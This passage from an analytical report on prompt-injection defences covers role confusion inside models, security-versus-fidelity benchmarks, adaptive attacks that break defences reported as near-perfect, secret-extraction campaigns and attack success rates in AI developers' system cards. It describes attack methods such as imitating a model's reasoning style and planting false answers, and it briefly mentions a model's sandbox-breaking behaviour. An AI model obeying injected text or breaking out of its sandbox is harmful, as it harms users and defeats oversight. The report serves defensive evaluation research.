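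The trained model refused 99.8 per cent of requests when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2 per cent when it was in the system prompt. Before the training, it refused 100 and 74 per cent respectively. The training had made the model's refusals depend less on the role, probably because it had learned to reject the sentence itself. An ordinary security test puts the sentence only in the user's message, so both versions would look almost perfect.

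Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples without any attacks, so that it couldn't learn to recognise them. Its resistance to one set of attacks rose from 10 to 90 per cent. But when the researchers swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message, its answers hardly changed. The model had learned that certain types of task, such as checking grammar, were usually instructions, and it followed them wherever they appeared.

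The researchers added swapped examples to the training, which removed this shortcut but exposed another, in which the model gave priority to whatever came first in the input. In one test, adding a few general sentences before the developer's main instruction reduced the success rate from 100 per cent to below 50. Meta-SecAlign reports a similar problem, in which a model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. Wang and colleagues expected that patching one shortcut at a time would go on indefinitely. They got better results by changing the position numbers inside the model to leave a gap between the system prompt and the user's message, which made the boundary easier to detect.

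### How a text sounds and who it seems to come from

Ye and colleagues looked inside the models to see which role the text seemed to have. They put passages from ordinary web pages in five sets of role tags: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning and its final answer. They recorded the model's internal values for each token, then trained a simple classifier to predict from these values which tags surrounded the passage. Each passage had the same words in all five versions, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

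For any token t, the classifier gives a probability for each role. The researchers call the probability for the user role "Userness":

Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

where hₜ stands for the model's internal values at that token. They then measured text from 200 real conversations on four open models. When they put users' messages in tool tags, average Userness should have dropped to almost zero. Instead it stayed between 76 and 88 per cent, and the probability for the tool role never exceeded 20 per cent. A classifier trained only on the effect of tags was therefore responding to the way people write to a chatbot. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents a user's tag and a user's style in much the same way, and that style has more influence when the two conflict.

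To find out whether this affects behaviour, they tested attacks that imitated the style of a model's private reasoning, which models normally trust. They then had another model remove that style from each text while keeping its argument. The average attack success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent, and the classifier's probability that the text was the model's own reasoning fell from 79 to 29 per cent.

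The strength of an attack's argument seems to have mattered little. In a separate test, absurd arguments in the right style worked 60 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for plausible ones. So the rewritten attacks probably didn't fail because rewriting had made their arguments less convincing.

The drop from 61 to 10 per cent comes from tests in which the user was the attacker, so most people would call these attacks jailbreaks. Another experiment tested indirect injection with 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied. Attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 per cent in the group with the highest. The classifier makes its measurement before the model writes anything, so Ye and colleagues suggest that developers might use it to detect attacks. They did not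 test it against attackers who try to fool the classifier as well as the model.

### Ignoring text and processing it

In the example with the crows, a model will probably answer "negative" whether it reads the extra question as part of the comment or skips it. SEP counts both as separation, so even a perfect score doesn't show which one happened.

SecFid, the benchmark by Hermon and colleagues that includes the list of universities, uses cases where these two behaviours give different answers. It reports two rates:

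- Security is the share of answers in which the model did not execute the probe.
- Fidelity is the share of answers in which the model did not ignore the probe.

Refusals and garbled answers also count as not ignoring the probe, so fidelity is not the share of answers that handle it correctly. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity of any model tested, but processed the probe as data in only 57.1 per cent of cases. With SecAlign, it ignored more probes but also processed more of them as data (70.1 per cent), because it no longer obeyed so many.

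Two defences on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B show what an attack success rate can hide. The model executed the probe in 0.7 per cent of cases with SecAlign and 1.9 per cent with DefensiveTokens, a method that adds a few special tokens to the input. On an ordinary test, they would look about equally good. Hermon and colleagues then examined only the cases in which the undefended model had obeyed the probe:

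| What the defended model did instead | SecAlign | DefensiveTokens |
|---|---|---|
| Processed the probe as data | 54.0% | 26.8% |
| Ignored the probe | 36.6% | 60.3% |

DefensiveTokens mostly stopped the attacks by dropping the text. A model that dropped every suspicious sentence would have an attack success rate of zero without separating instructions from data.

Closed models showed the same tradeoff between security and fidelity. Claude Opus 4.6 had 85.2 per cent security and 67.7 per cent fidelity, while Gemini 3 Flash had 63.4 and 90.4 per cent. Across three Claude models, security rose and fidelity fell as model size increased. Letting models reason for longer before answering helped more. The highest reasoning setting raised security by an average of 12.6 percentage points and lowered fidelity by only 0.9.

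The wording of the probe also changed how models responded, which fits the findings of Ye and colleagues. Models obeyed 12.0 per cent of plain questions and 37.0 per cent of probes that pretended the original task was already finished. When a probe openly told them to abandon the task, they more often left the probe out altogether. All of these probes were in the data, so a model that relied on the source would have treated them alike.

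In an extra test with 252 tool-using tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 all scored 100 per cent on security, but their fidelity ranged from 53.2 to 72.6 per cent. A customer who saw only the attack success rate would miss this shortfall in fidelity.

Ignoring a sentence isn't always a mistake, because the cost depends on the job. Hermon and colleagues give a simple rule for a system that must either keep a suspicious passage or drop it. If α is the probability that the passage is unsafe, the system should drop it when

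α > C_fid ÷ (C_fid + C_sec)

where C_fid is the cost of losing legitimate text and C_sec is the cost of obeying an attack. As an illustration, if an attack on a payment agent would cost 99 times as much as a lost sentence, the agent should drop anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe. If a lost sentence costs a translator nine times as much as an attack, the threshold is 90 per cent.

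Training can still improve the trade-off between processing a probe and not obeying it. Hermon and colleagues trained the smaller SecAlign model to prefer processing a probe over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On document editing, which they had left out of training, the processing rate rose from 43.2 to 80.6 per cent, and the model still executed fewer than 1 per cent of the probes. The researchers did not test whether a model that keeps more of the attacker's text is easier for a persistent attacker to mislead.

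### From open models to the strongest closed ones

The evidence about closed models comes almost entirely from their answers. Chen and colleagues warn that commercial services may have secret defences around the model as well as inside it, so the results don't allow a direct comparison with open models. If GPT-5 ignores an injection, an outsider can't tell whether the model recognised its source or a separate filter helped. The results also may not apply to the stronger models companies have released since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

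Outside researchers can't run the role classifiers on closed models, because the classifiers need a model's internal values, which only the company running the model can see. Ye and colleagues used them on models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and did not test larger ones. Their reasoning-style attack also worked on closed models, including 17 to 52 per cent of the time on three versions of GPT-5. The researchers would expect this if closed models confused roles in the same way, but it doesn't prove that those models do.

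## Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

Most published success rates for prompt injection come from fixed test sets, where researchers run the same prewritten list of attacks against every defence. This makes results easy to compare, but a defence can stop almost every attack on the list and still fail against an attacker who studies the defence and adapts the attack to it.

The list measures average-case robustness, whereas security depends on the worst case. If s(a) is the chance that attack a succeeds against a particular defence, a fixed test set of n attacks gives

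average rate = [s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₙ)] ÷ n

An adaptive attacker looks for the best single attack, so the user's risk depends on

worst-case rate = the largest s(a) among all the attacks that the attacker could find

Suppose a defence stops 999 of the 1,000 attacks in a test set, and the remaining one always works. The attacks' average success rate is 0.1 per cent, but the worst-case rate is 100 per cent. An attacker who knows about the one that works has no reason to use any other. Even if all 1,000 failed, the worst-case rate could still be 100 per cent, because the test set contains only a tiny share of the sentences an attacker could write. Tests can show that the worst case is at least as bad as the most successful attack found so far, but they can't put an upper limit on it.

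### The precedent of adversarial images

Researchers in image recognition met this problem first. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. If the classifier f gives the original image x its correct label y, an adversarial example x′ satisfies

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

where ε is the largest permitted change. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a cat that a model recognised with 88 per cent confidence. After a change that people can barely see, the model was 99 per cent confident that the picture showed guacamole.

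Developers train an image classifier by calculating how each parameter affects the error, then adjusting the parameters to reduce it. An attacker can use the same kind of gradient calculation to alter an image and increase the error. Researchers published many defences against this, and most seemed to work until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to the usual attacks, which depend on it, for example by adding randomness. The adversarial examples still existed, and the researchers found them by other means, defeating six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Classifiers protected only by one of those six were right at most 9 per cent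 of the time under attack. But one of the other two defences, which trained the classifier on adversarial examples generated during training, kept 47 per cent accuracy under adaptive attacks, and the results did not contradict its designers' claims.

Designers then began to test their defences against adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, compared with a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr, who later helped design CaMeL, and his colleagues picked thirteen recent defences and got past every one. Almost all the designers had run adaptive tests, but often they had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without changing it to fit theirs. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

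Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because someone has to work out what each defence depends on. A paper's mention of "adaptive attacks" is therefore weak evidence that its defence works, unless the paper also shows how hard the designers tried to break it.

Image classifiers still have no good general defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that training on adversarial examples is robust in tests, but protects only against the kind of change used in training and makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Other methods have mathematical guarantees, but these usually cover only changes even smaller than the ones people fail to notice. Carlini counts more than 9,000 papers on the subject and says progress on one standard test has levelled off.

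Carlini expected defences for language models to be harder to judge than defences for image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier has an exact mathematical goal and a gradient that leads towards it, while the goals of attacks on language models are hard to put into a formula. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model. There are far fewer possible texts than images, though, which might make language models easier to defend.

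### Twelve defences and 500 attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The fourteen researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, and one, Chawin Sitawarin, had helped design StruQ, a defence they attacked. They attacked twelve defences of four kinds, ten for prompt injection and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, for jailbreaks.

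| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | DataSentinel | Over 80%, on a different measure |
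| | MELON | 95% |

Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates close to zero. Spotlighting's rate was as low as 1 per cent against AgentDojo's fixed attack, and Meta-SecAlign's reported rate was 2 per cent. The last group of defences hides something from the attacker. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares the two runs. Attacks against it succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacking program had no information about the defence, and 95 per cent when it was told how MELON worked.

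Nasr and colleagues used three automated methods, choosing for each defence the ones they expected to work. They checked the successes by hand, because automated scoring can count an attack as successful when it didn't achieve its goal. For the defences they tested in AgentDojo, they also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges covered ten models and five defences, and participants beat every challenge. They could watch the agent work, but didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

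People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of them, with up to 800 tries at each, and at least one person succeeded in every one. Hundreds of people were competing against a single run of the search, so this doesn't mean that the average participant was better than the search, and repeated runs would probably have done better. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

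The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers followed each defence's original test where they could, and those tests differ. The researchers also left out CaMeL and similar systems. These systems fix their plans before reading any untrusted text, so the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Five of the fourteen researchers had also helped design CaMeL. The reason for leaving these systems out is sound, but the results therefore don't apply to system-level defences.

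The result for Meta-SecAlign is consistent with later tests by Peng and colleagues, in which PISmith beat the defense nearly as often on a different model and different tasks.

### The same defence on different models

An appendix to the study by Nasr and colleagues gives results for each model, some of which appear below. "Fixed" refers to AgentDojo's standard attack and "adaptive" to the automated search.

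| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting's 1 per cent came from a test on Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly changed even the fixed attack's success rate. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, with or without a defence. A company that added PromptGuard to GPT-5 Mini and ran the fixed test would get a perfect score, although the adaptive attack succeeded just as often as it did without PromptGuard.

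Some defences also helped against adaptive attacks. Spotlighting and PIGuard both brought the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini down to about half. The researchers think a larger budget would raise it again, but they didn't test this.

A defence can also make an attack slower to find. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful searches typically took 13 tries without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. But PIGuard cut the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini completed from 74 to 39 per cent.

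In one of the contest's challenges, 11.1 per cent of submissions fooled an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in its slower reasoning mode. With MELON as the defence, 0.4 per cent did. MELON cut the average success rate by a factor of nearly 28, but it did not eliminate the worst case. At least one submission still worked, and a real attacker could have reused its text.

### Five hundred rounds against three secrets

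Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, studied how long defences last. They put three secrets, including a login token, in the system prompt of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacking program that used the same model tried to extract them, making ten attempts per round and learning from the replies. They tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks in total.

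After 25 rounds, most defences looked strong. None had failed completely, though several had begun to leak parts of the system prompt. The researchers then continued until the chatbot had revealed nearly everything or 500 rounds had passed.

| Defence | Round of the near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's message | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's message | 84 |
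| Priority labels on each part of the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Checking the reply with ordinary code | None in 500 |
| All of these together | None in 500 |

For most of each campaign the attacks achieved almost nothing, and then one revealed nearly everything in a single round. A tester who stopped after 200 rounds would have seen no sign that the last two prompt-based defences would later fail. The exact round numbers matter less, because they appear to come from one campaign per defence. The priority labels were only words in the prompt, so their failure isn't evidence about models that OpenAI trained to follow an instruction hierarchy.

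The successful defence blocked any reply that contained text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues tested it alone and with the other defences, running each configuration three times for 500 rounds, and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That total may refer to each configuration, since six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000. They conclude that ordinary code, not the model, must enforce security.

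That conclusion may be right, but this experiment only weakly supports it. The scoring program counted a leak only if the reply contained exact text from the system prompt, which is what the filter blocked, so the filter was almost certain to get a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring program would miss a secret that the chatbot paraphrased, encoded or spelled out letter by letter.

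The task is also unusually easy to police because the developer knows in advance exactly which strings must not appear in the output. The developer of an agent that pays bills has no such list, because an injection can change the recipient of a payment without any secret appearing in the output. The study also did not test indirect injection, since the attacker was the user.

One result favours the model-level defences more than the paper's summary suggests. When the researchers removed only the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10. Revealing one of the three secrets word for word scored 0.30, so none of the attacks did that. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its product.

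### Testing defences on one platform

Comparing defences is difficult when every team chooses its own attacks. In April 2026 Geng and colleagues released PIArena, a platform that lets researchers run any of its attacks against any of its defences. They compared eight earlier benchmarks, including AgentDojo and SEP, and found that all used fixed attacks. PIArena adds an adaptive attack, in which a second language model rewrites the injection based on how the defence responds.

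The table shows averages for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, over 13 sets of tasks. Utility is the score on legitimate tasks when there is no attack.

| Defence | Utility | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 7% | 21% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 45% |
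| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 92% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 79% |

PISanitizer, which tries to remove injections from the text, would have looked like an excellent choice if only the fixed attack had been tested. Attention Tracker resisted the adaptive attack, but only by rejecting so much text that it was nearly useless. SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, was the best compromise, though it lowered utility by 16 points. Its 21 per cent attack success rate is far below the rate that Nasr and colleagues reached against Meta-SecAlign, but the models and tasks were different. The attacker in PIArena was also a small model, so a stronger one might well do better.

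Replacing one fixed set of attacks with another can matter as much as adapting the attacks to a defence. On two older test sets, the attack success rate was 0 per cent against PromptGuard, PIGuard and Attention Tracker. Geng and colleagues wrote new injections that fitted the documents around them and asked for things a real attacker might want, such as a phishing link or a false error message in the answer. In a question-answering test, GPT-5 followed 70 per cent of these without further disguise, Gemini 3 Pro 83 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 31 per cent. GPT-5 had resisted nearly every attack in AgentDojo when Chen and colleagues tested it.

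PIArena also includes a borderline case of prompt injection, in which the user asks a factual question and the attacker plants a false answer in the documents. This misled the undefended model 81 per cent of the time. PIGuard made no difference, while SecAlign++ reduced the rate to 58 per cent. The planted text need not contain any instruction, so a defence that looks for instructions may find nothing, and the model would have to know which document is true.

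### What a test can establish

Even a much better platform would leave a logical problem. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley points out that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. Even after years without an attack, one may still come. Herley mentions having used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. That doesn't prove the password is safe, but nothing can refute a warning that somebody will guess it one day, either.

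A single successful attack refutes the claim that a defence is enough, but no observation can refute the claim that a defence is necessary, because that would take a system that lacks the defence and is known to be secure. Herley argues that security advice accumulates for this reason, since new attacks give people grounds to add measures but nothing they observe gives them grounds to remove one. If a developer adds delimiters, a reminder and two detectors to an email assistant and nothing goes wrong, the developer can't tell which of the four mattered, or whether any did.

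Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. "Our model resists prompt injection" is too vague to test. A company could instead claim that an attacker who has 800 tries and sees only the agent's replies will succeed in fewer than 5 per cent of attacks on a named set of tasks. That claim could turn out to be false, so outsiders can learn something from it, especially if the company lets them try to refute it.

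A mathematical proof doesn't avoid the problem entirely. Herley and van Oorschot explain in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that a proof gives certainty only about what follows from its assumptions, and that we have to observe the real world to know whether it fits them. CaMeL's guarantee, for example, applies only where its assumptions hold.

Testing is still useful. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security tools to a fishing net. Some fish will slip through any net, but each one that does shows where to mend it. Nasr and colleagues take a similar view of their own field. They write that the most a good evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that result is useful only if the testers tried hard.

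### Whether such attackers are realistic

A developer might object that these tests are unfair. Real attackers rarely know how a defence works, can't make endless attempts unnoticed, and don't have a research laboratory's computers. A defence that stops everyone except an attacker with those advantages may be good enough.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power, so that a defence doesn't look strong just because the attacker was weak. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may rely on an attack needing too much computation, as encryption does, but breaking good encryption would take more than anyone can perform. They don't think a defence deserves the same confidence if a cluster of ordinary processors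 can beat it in 24 hours.

The paper's own figures are a more practical answer to the objection. The automated search was limited to 800 tries per scenario and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Successful searches typically took between 13 and 110 tries, depending on the model and the defence. Many attackers could make that many attempts, and they could practise on their own account with the same assistant before sending anything to a victim. The objection is stronger for the detectors, because the search received each detector's confidence score, which an outsider would not normally see.

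Herley's argument counts against both developers and testers. One persistent attacker can disprove a developer's assumption that attackers will give up after ten tries, but if a tester assumes that attackers will spend a day of computing time, no number of years without such an attack can disprove it. Herley also notes that adapting an attack takes resources, and that assuming realistic limits on attackers makes it possible to estimate risks. How strong an attacker to plan for is therefore partly a judgement about what the system protects. A tool that summarises restaurant reviews doesn't need to withstand the same attacker as one that pays invoices.

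Later researchers have tested weaker attackers. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise the earlier attacks because their results are hard to reproduce, since people often helped create the attacks. Their attacker is a program that doesn't know which defence it faces or what the user will ask. It learns only how often each injection succeeds, and it gets only a few tries. They ran it against ten defences and five models.

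On GPT-4o-mini, five defences had kept the fixed attack's success rate close to zero, and the program raised the rate against four of them. Against PIGuard it rose from 0 to 28.0 per cent, well below the 71 per cent that Nasr and colleagues reported on a different model. Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked much more often when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained, instead of naming an action.

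*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern with attackers who could see only the results of their attempts. On Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time on average across defences, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8 per cent of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the two was 11.5 percentage points. The results are less dramatic when the attacker has realistic limits, but fixed tests still underestimate the risk.

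Progent, a system-level defence that checks every tool call against a list of permissions, was the only one of the five defences that held against Ma and colleagues' program. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* also tested Progent, on a small scale. Attacks in that test succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent, about six times as often as with it, and adapting the attack to Progent didn't help. The two results agree, but the second test used a single handwritten attack template on a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper also warns that designers have tested most system-level defences on the same kind of fixed list of attacks that once made Spotlighting and StruQ look safe.

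## What AI developers report about their own models

Developers can test their own models in ways that outsiders can't. They can switch off individual safeguards, hire professional attackers and repeat an attack thousands of times. Some publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. System cards are the main public evidence about the strongest closed models, but each number in them depends on how many attempts the attacker had, what the model was doing and which safeguards were on.

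Someone quoting the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could accurately give the success rate of prompt injection attacks as 0 or 78.6 per cent, depending on the test conditions. VentureBeat, a technology news site, drew the results from the 212-page card. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. But when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface and reasoned at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

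### Success over repeated attempts

Anthropic usually reports two rates for the same test: the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The second rate can be much higher, and it is closer to what a persistent attacker can expect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes a coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. Against the older Opus 4.8, 7.03 per cent of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 23 of the 40 scenarios.

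It is tempting to calculate one rate from the other. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table compares this formula with published results. The rows for Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The row for Opus 4.5 comes from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

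| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula gives too high a figure every time. Rounding doesn't explain this, even for Opus 5, because the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2 per cent is 0.15 per cent, which would still give 2.2 per cent over 15 attempts.

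The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If each of m scenarios has its own chance of success, p₁ to pₘ, the share that fall within k attempts is on average

[(1 − (1 − p₁)ᵏ) + … + (1 − (1 − pₘ)ᵏ)] ÷ m

This is never higher than the value the simple formula gives for the average p. The attacker soon succeeds in an easy scenario, where further successes don't increase it, but may still fail in a very hard one after 200 attempts.

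Opus 5's computer-use test had 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. With extended reasoning and no safeguards, 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54 per cent), all in one scenario. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would be expected to get through in 66 per cent of scenarios, rather than one in 14. In the vulnerable scenario, 7.5 per cent of attempts worked. At that rate, an attacker would have a 69 per cent chance of succeeding within 15 tries if the attempts were independent. The overall average therefore understates the risk to a user whose work resembles that scenario.

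The Opus 4.6 figures of 78.6 and 57.1 per cent fit the same pattern. They match 11 and 8 out of 14 when rounded, so Anthropic probably used 14 scenarios then too. If so, three scenarios withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards. If every attempt had a 17.8 per cent chance of success, the probability of 200 failures in a row would be about 1 in 10¹⁷.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan built its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark with several model developers, including Anthropic, and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The attacks come from competitions in which members of the public tried to trick leading models into causing harm that is hard to undo, such as stealing private data, destroying files or making payments. The version Anthropic used in July 2026 had 28 scenarios involving coding, other tools and computer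 use. Its 1,130 attacks had all transferred well from one model to another.

Opus 5 had the best result. An attacker had a 0.2 per cent chance of success with one attempt and a 2.0 per cent chance within 15, compared with 0.5 and 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 3.1 and 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the best model from any developer other than Anthropic, the chance within 15 attempts was 16.5 per cent.

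These 15 attempts come from a fixed list of attacks that people developed against other models, so the attacks are not adjusted in response to Opus 5's replies. Anthropic warns in the card that fixed lists "can provide a false sense of security", citing the paper in which Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences.

The conditions were also unequal. Gray Swan's benchmark tested the Claude models without additional safeguards but reached other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some. Such safeguards would favour the other companies' models, so they can't explain Claude's lead. A bigger problem is that a model does worse against attacks that contestants wrote for it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had been a target in the competition, and Anthropic noted that Gemini's result was therefore not directly comparable.

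Anthropic adopted this benchmark because its models had scored near the maximum on the previous one, Agent Red Teaming, for several releases. Replacing a test that has become too easy makes sense, but it means later results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. In the earlier Gray Swan test, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. Opus 5's 0.2 per cent does not show a 23-fold improvement, because the attacks are different.

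### No successes in 129 browser scenarios

The Opus 5 card reports that no attacks succeeded when Anthropic tested the model as a browser agent with auto mode on. The test covered 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model would definitely see the attack, and a program checked whether the attack had achieved its goal.

Auto mode adds two detectors to the model, one that checks incoming text for injected instructions and one that blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Without these safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70 per cent of all attempts, and at least once in 11 of the 129 scenarios. In those 11 scenarios, an average of more than 40 per cent of attempts succeeded.

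The zero result is mostly evidence about auto mode, because no attack on Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded with auto mode on either, although 29.7 per cent of attempts worked without it. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what users do, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent of scenarios, at 95 per cent confidence. They are not a random sample, and an attacker who studied auto mode might do better in any of them.

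The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted this result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection. The two are compatible because OpenAI was talking about every attack anyone might devise, while Anthropic's report of zero successful attacks covers only those in one test. David C reached much the same conclusion as OpenAI in the same month. In writing about its browser agent, Anthropic also calls prompt injection an active area of research and says human attackers are consistently better than automated systems at finding creative attacks.

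### The same model in two system cards

Less than six weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic published new figures for the same model in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a more capable model. The table shows results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning and without safeguards against injection.

| Test of Opus 5 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |
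| Coding, share of attempts | 0.56% | 2.68% |
| Coding with a stronger attacker, share of attempts | – | 90.93% |
| Computer use, share of attempts | 0.54% | 0.18% |
| Browser, share of attempts | 3.70% | 2.09% |

The same model had been given different tests. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its benchmark, and Anthropic had cut the browser test from 129 scenarios to 110. In September Anthropic also tested its models with their blocking classifiers on. These detect dangerous requests about hacking or biology and can pass a request to an older model. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 57 per cent of the requests sent to Opus 5 that received a valid response, because those requests had set off the hacking classifier. No requests to Sonnet 5, another Claude model, were passed on in this way, and its rate in the same test stayed at about 0.3 per cent.

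A safeguard against one kind of misuse can therefore make injection easier by sending the attack to a weaker model. In the same coding test, 9.26 per cent of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but the classifier had sent 95 per cent of the requests to Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the others, because the requests sent to Opus 4.8 may have contained the more dangerous attacks.

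*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, blocked about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Its attack success rate in coding could therefore fall simply because Opus 4.8 answers fewer requests in its place, and any comparison with Fable 5.2 has to take this into account.

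Both coding tests used Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks through search, trial and error, and human advice. The largest number in the table comes from a new version, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93 per cent of its attempts against Opus 5 and at least once in all 40 scenarios. Detectors that check incoming text lowered its success rate to 18.21 per cent, but it still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Against Fable 5.1 without those detectors, 56.87 per cent of attempts succeeded, all of them on requests that Opus 4.8 had answered.

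Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios used to test it, and it had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker wouldn't know the victim's exact setup and would risk detection with every failed attempt. These objections are fair, but Anthropic still plans to use the new version as its main coding test. The results also show that the July rate of 0.56 per cent reflected the old attacker's limits as much as the model's strength.

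### What the downward trend establishes

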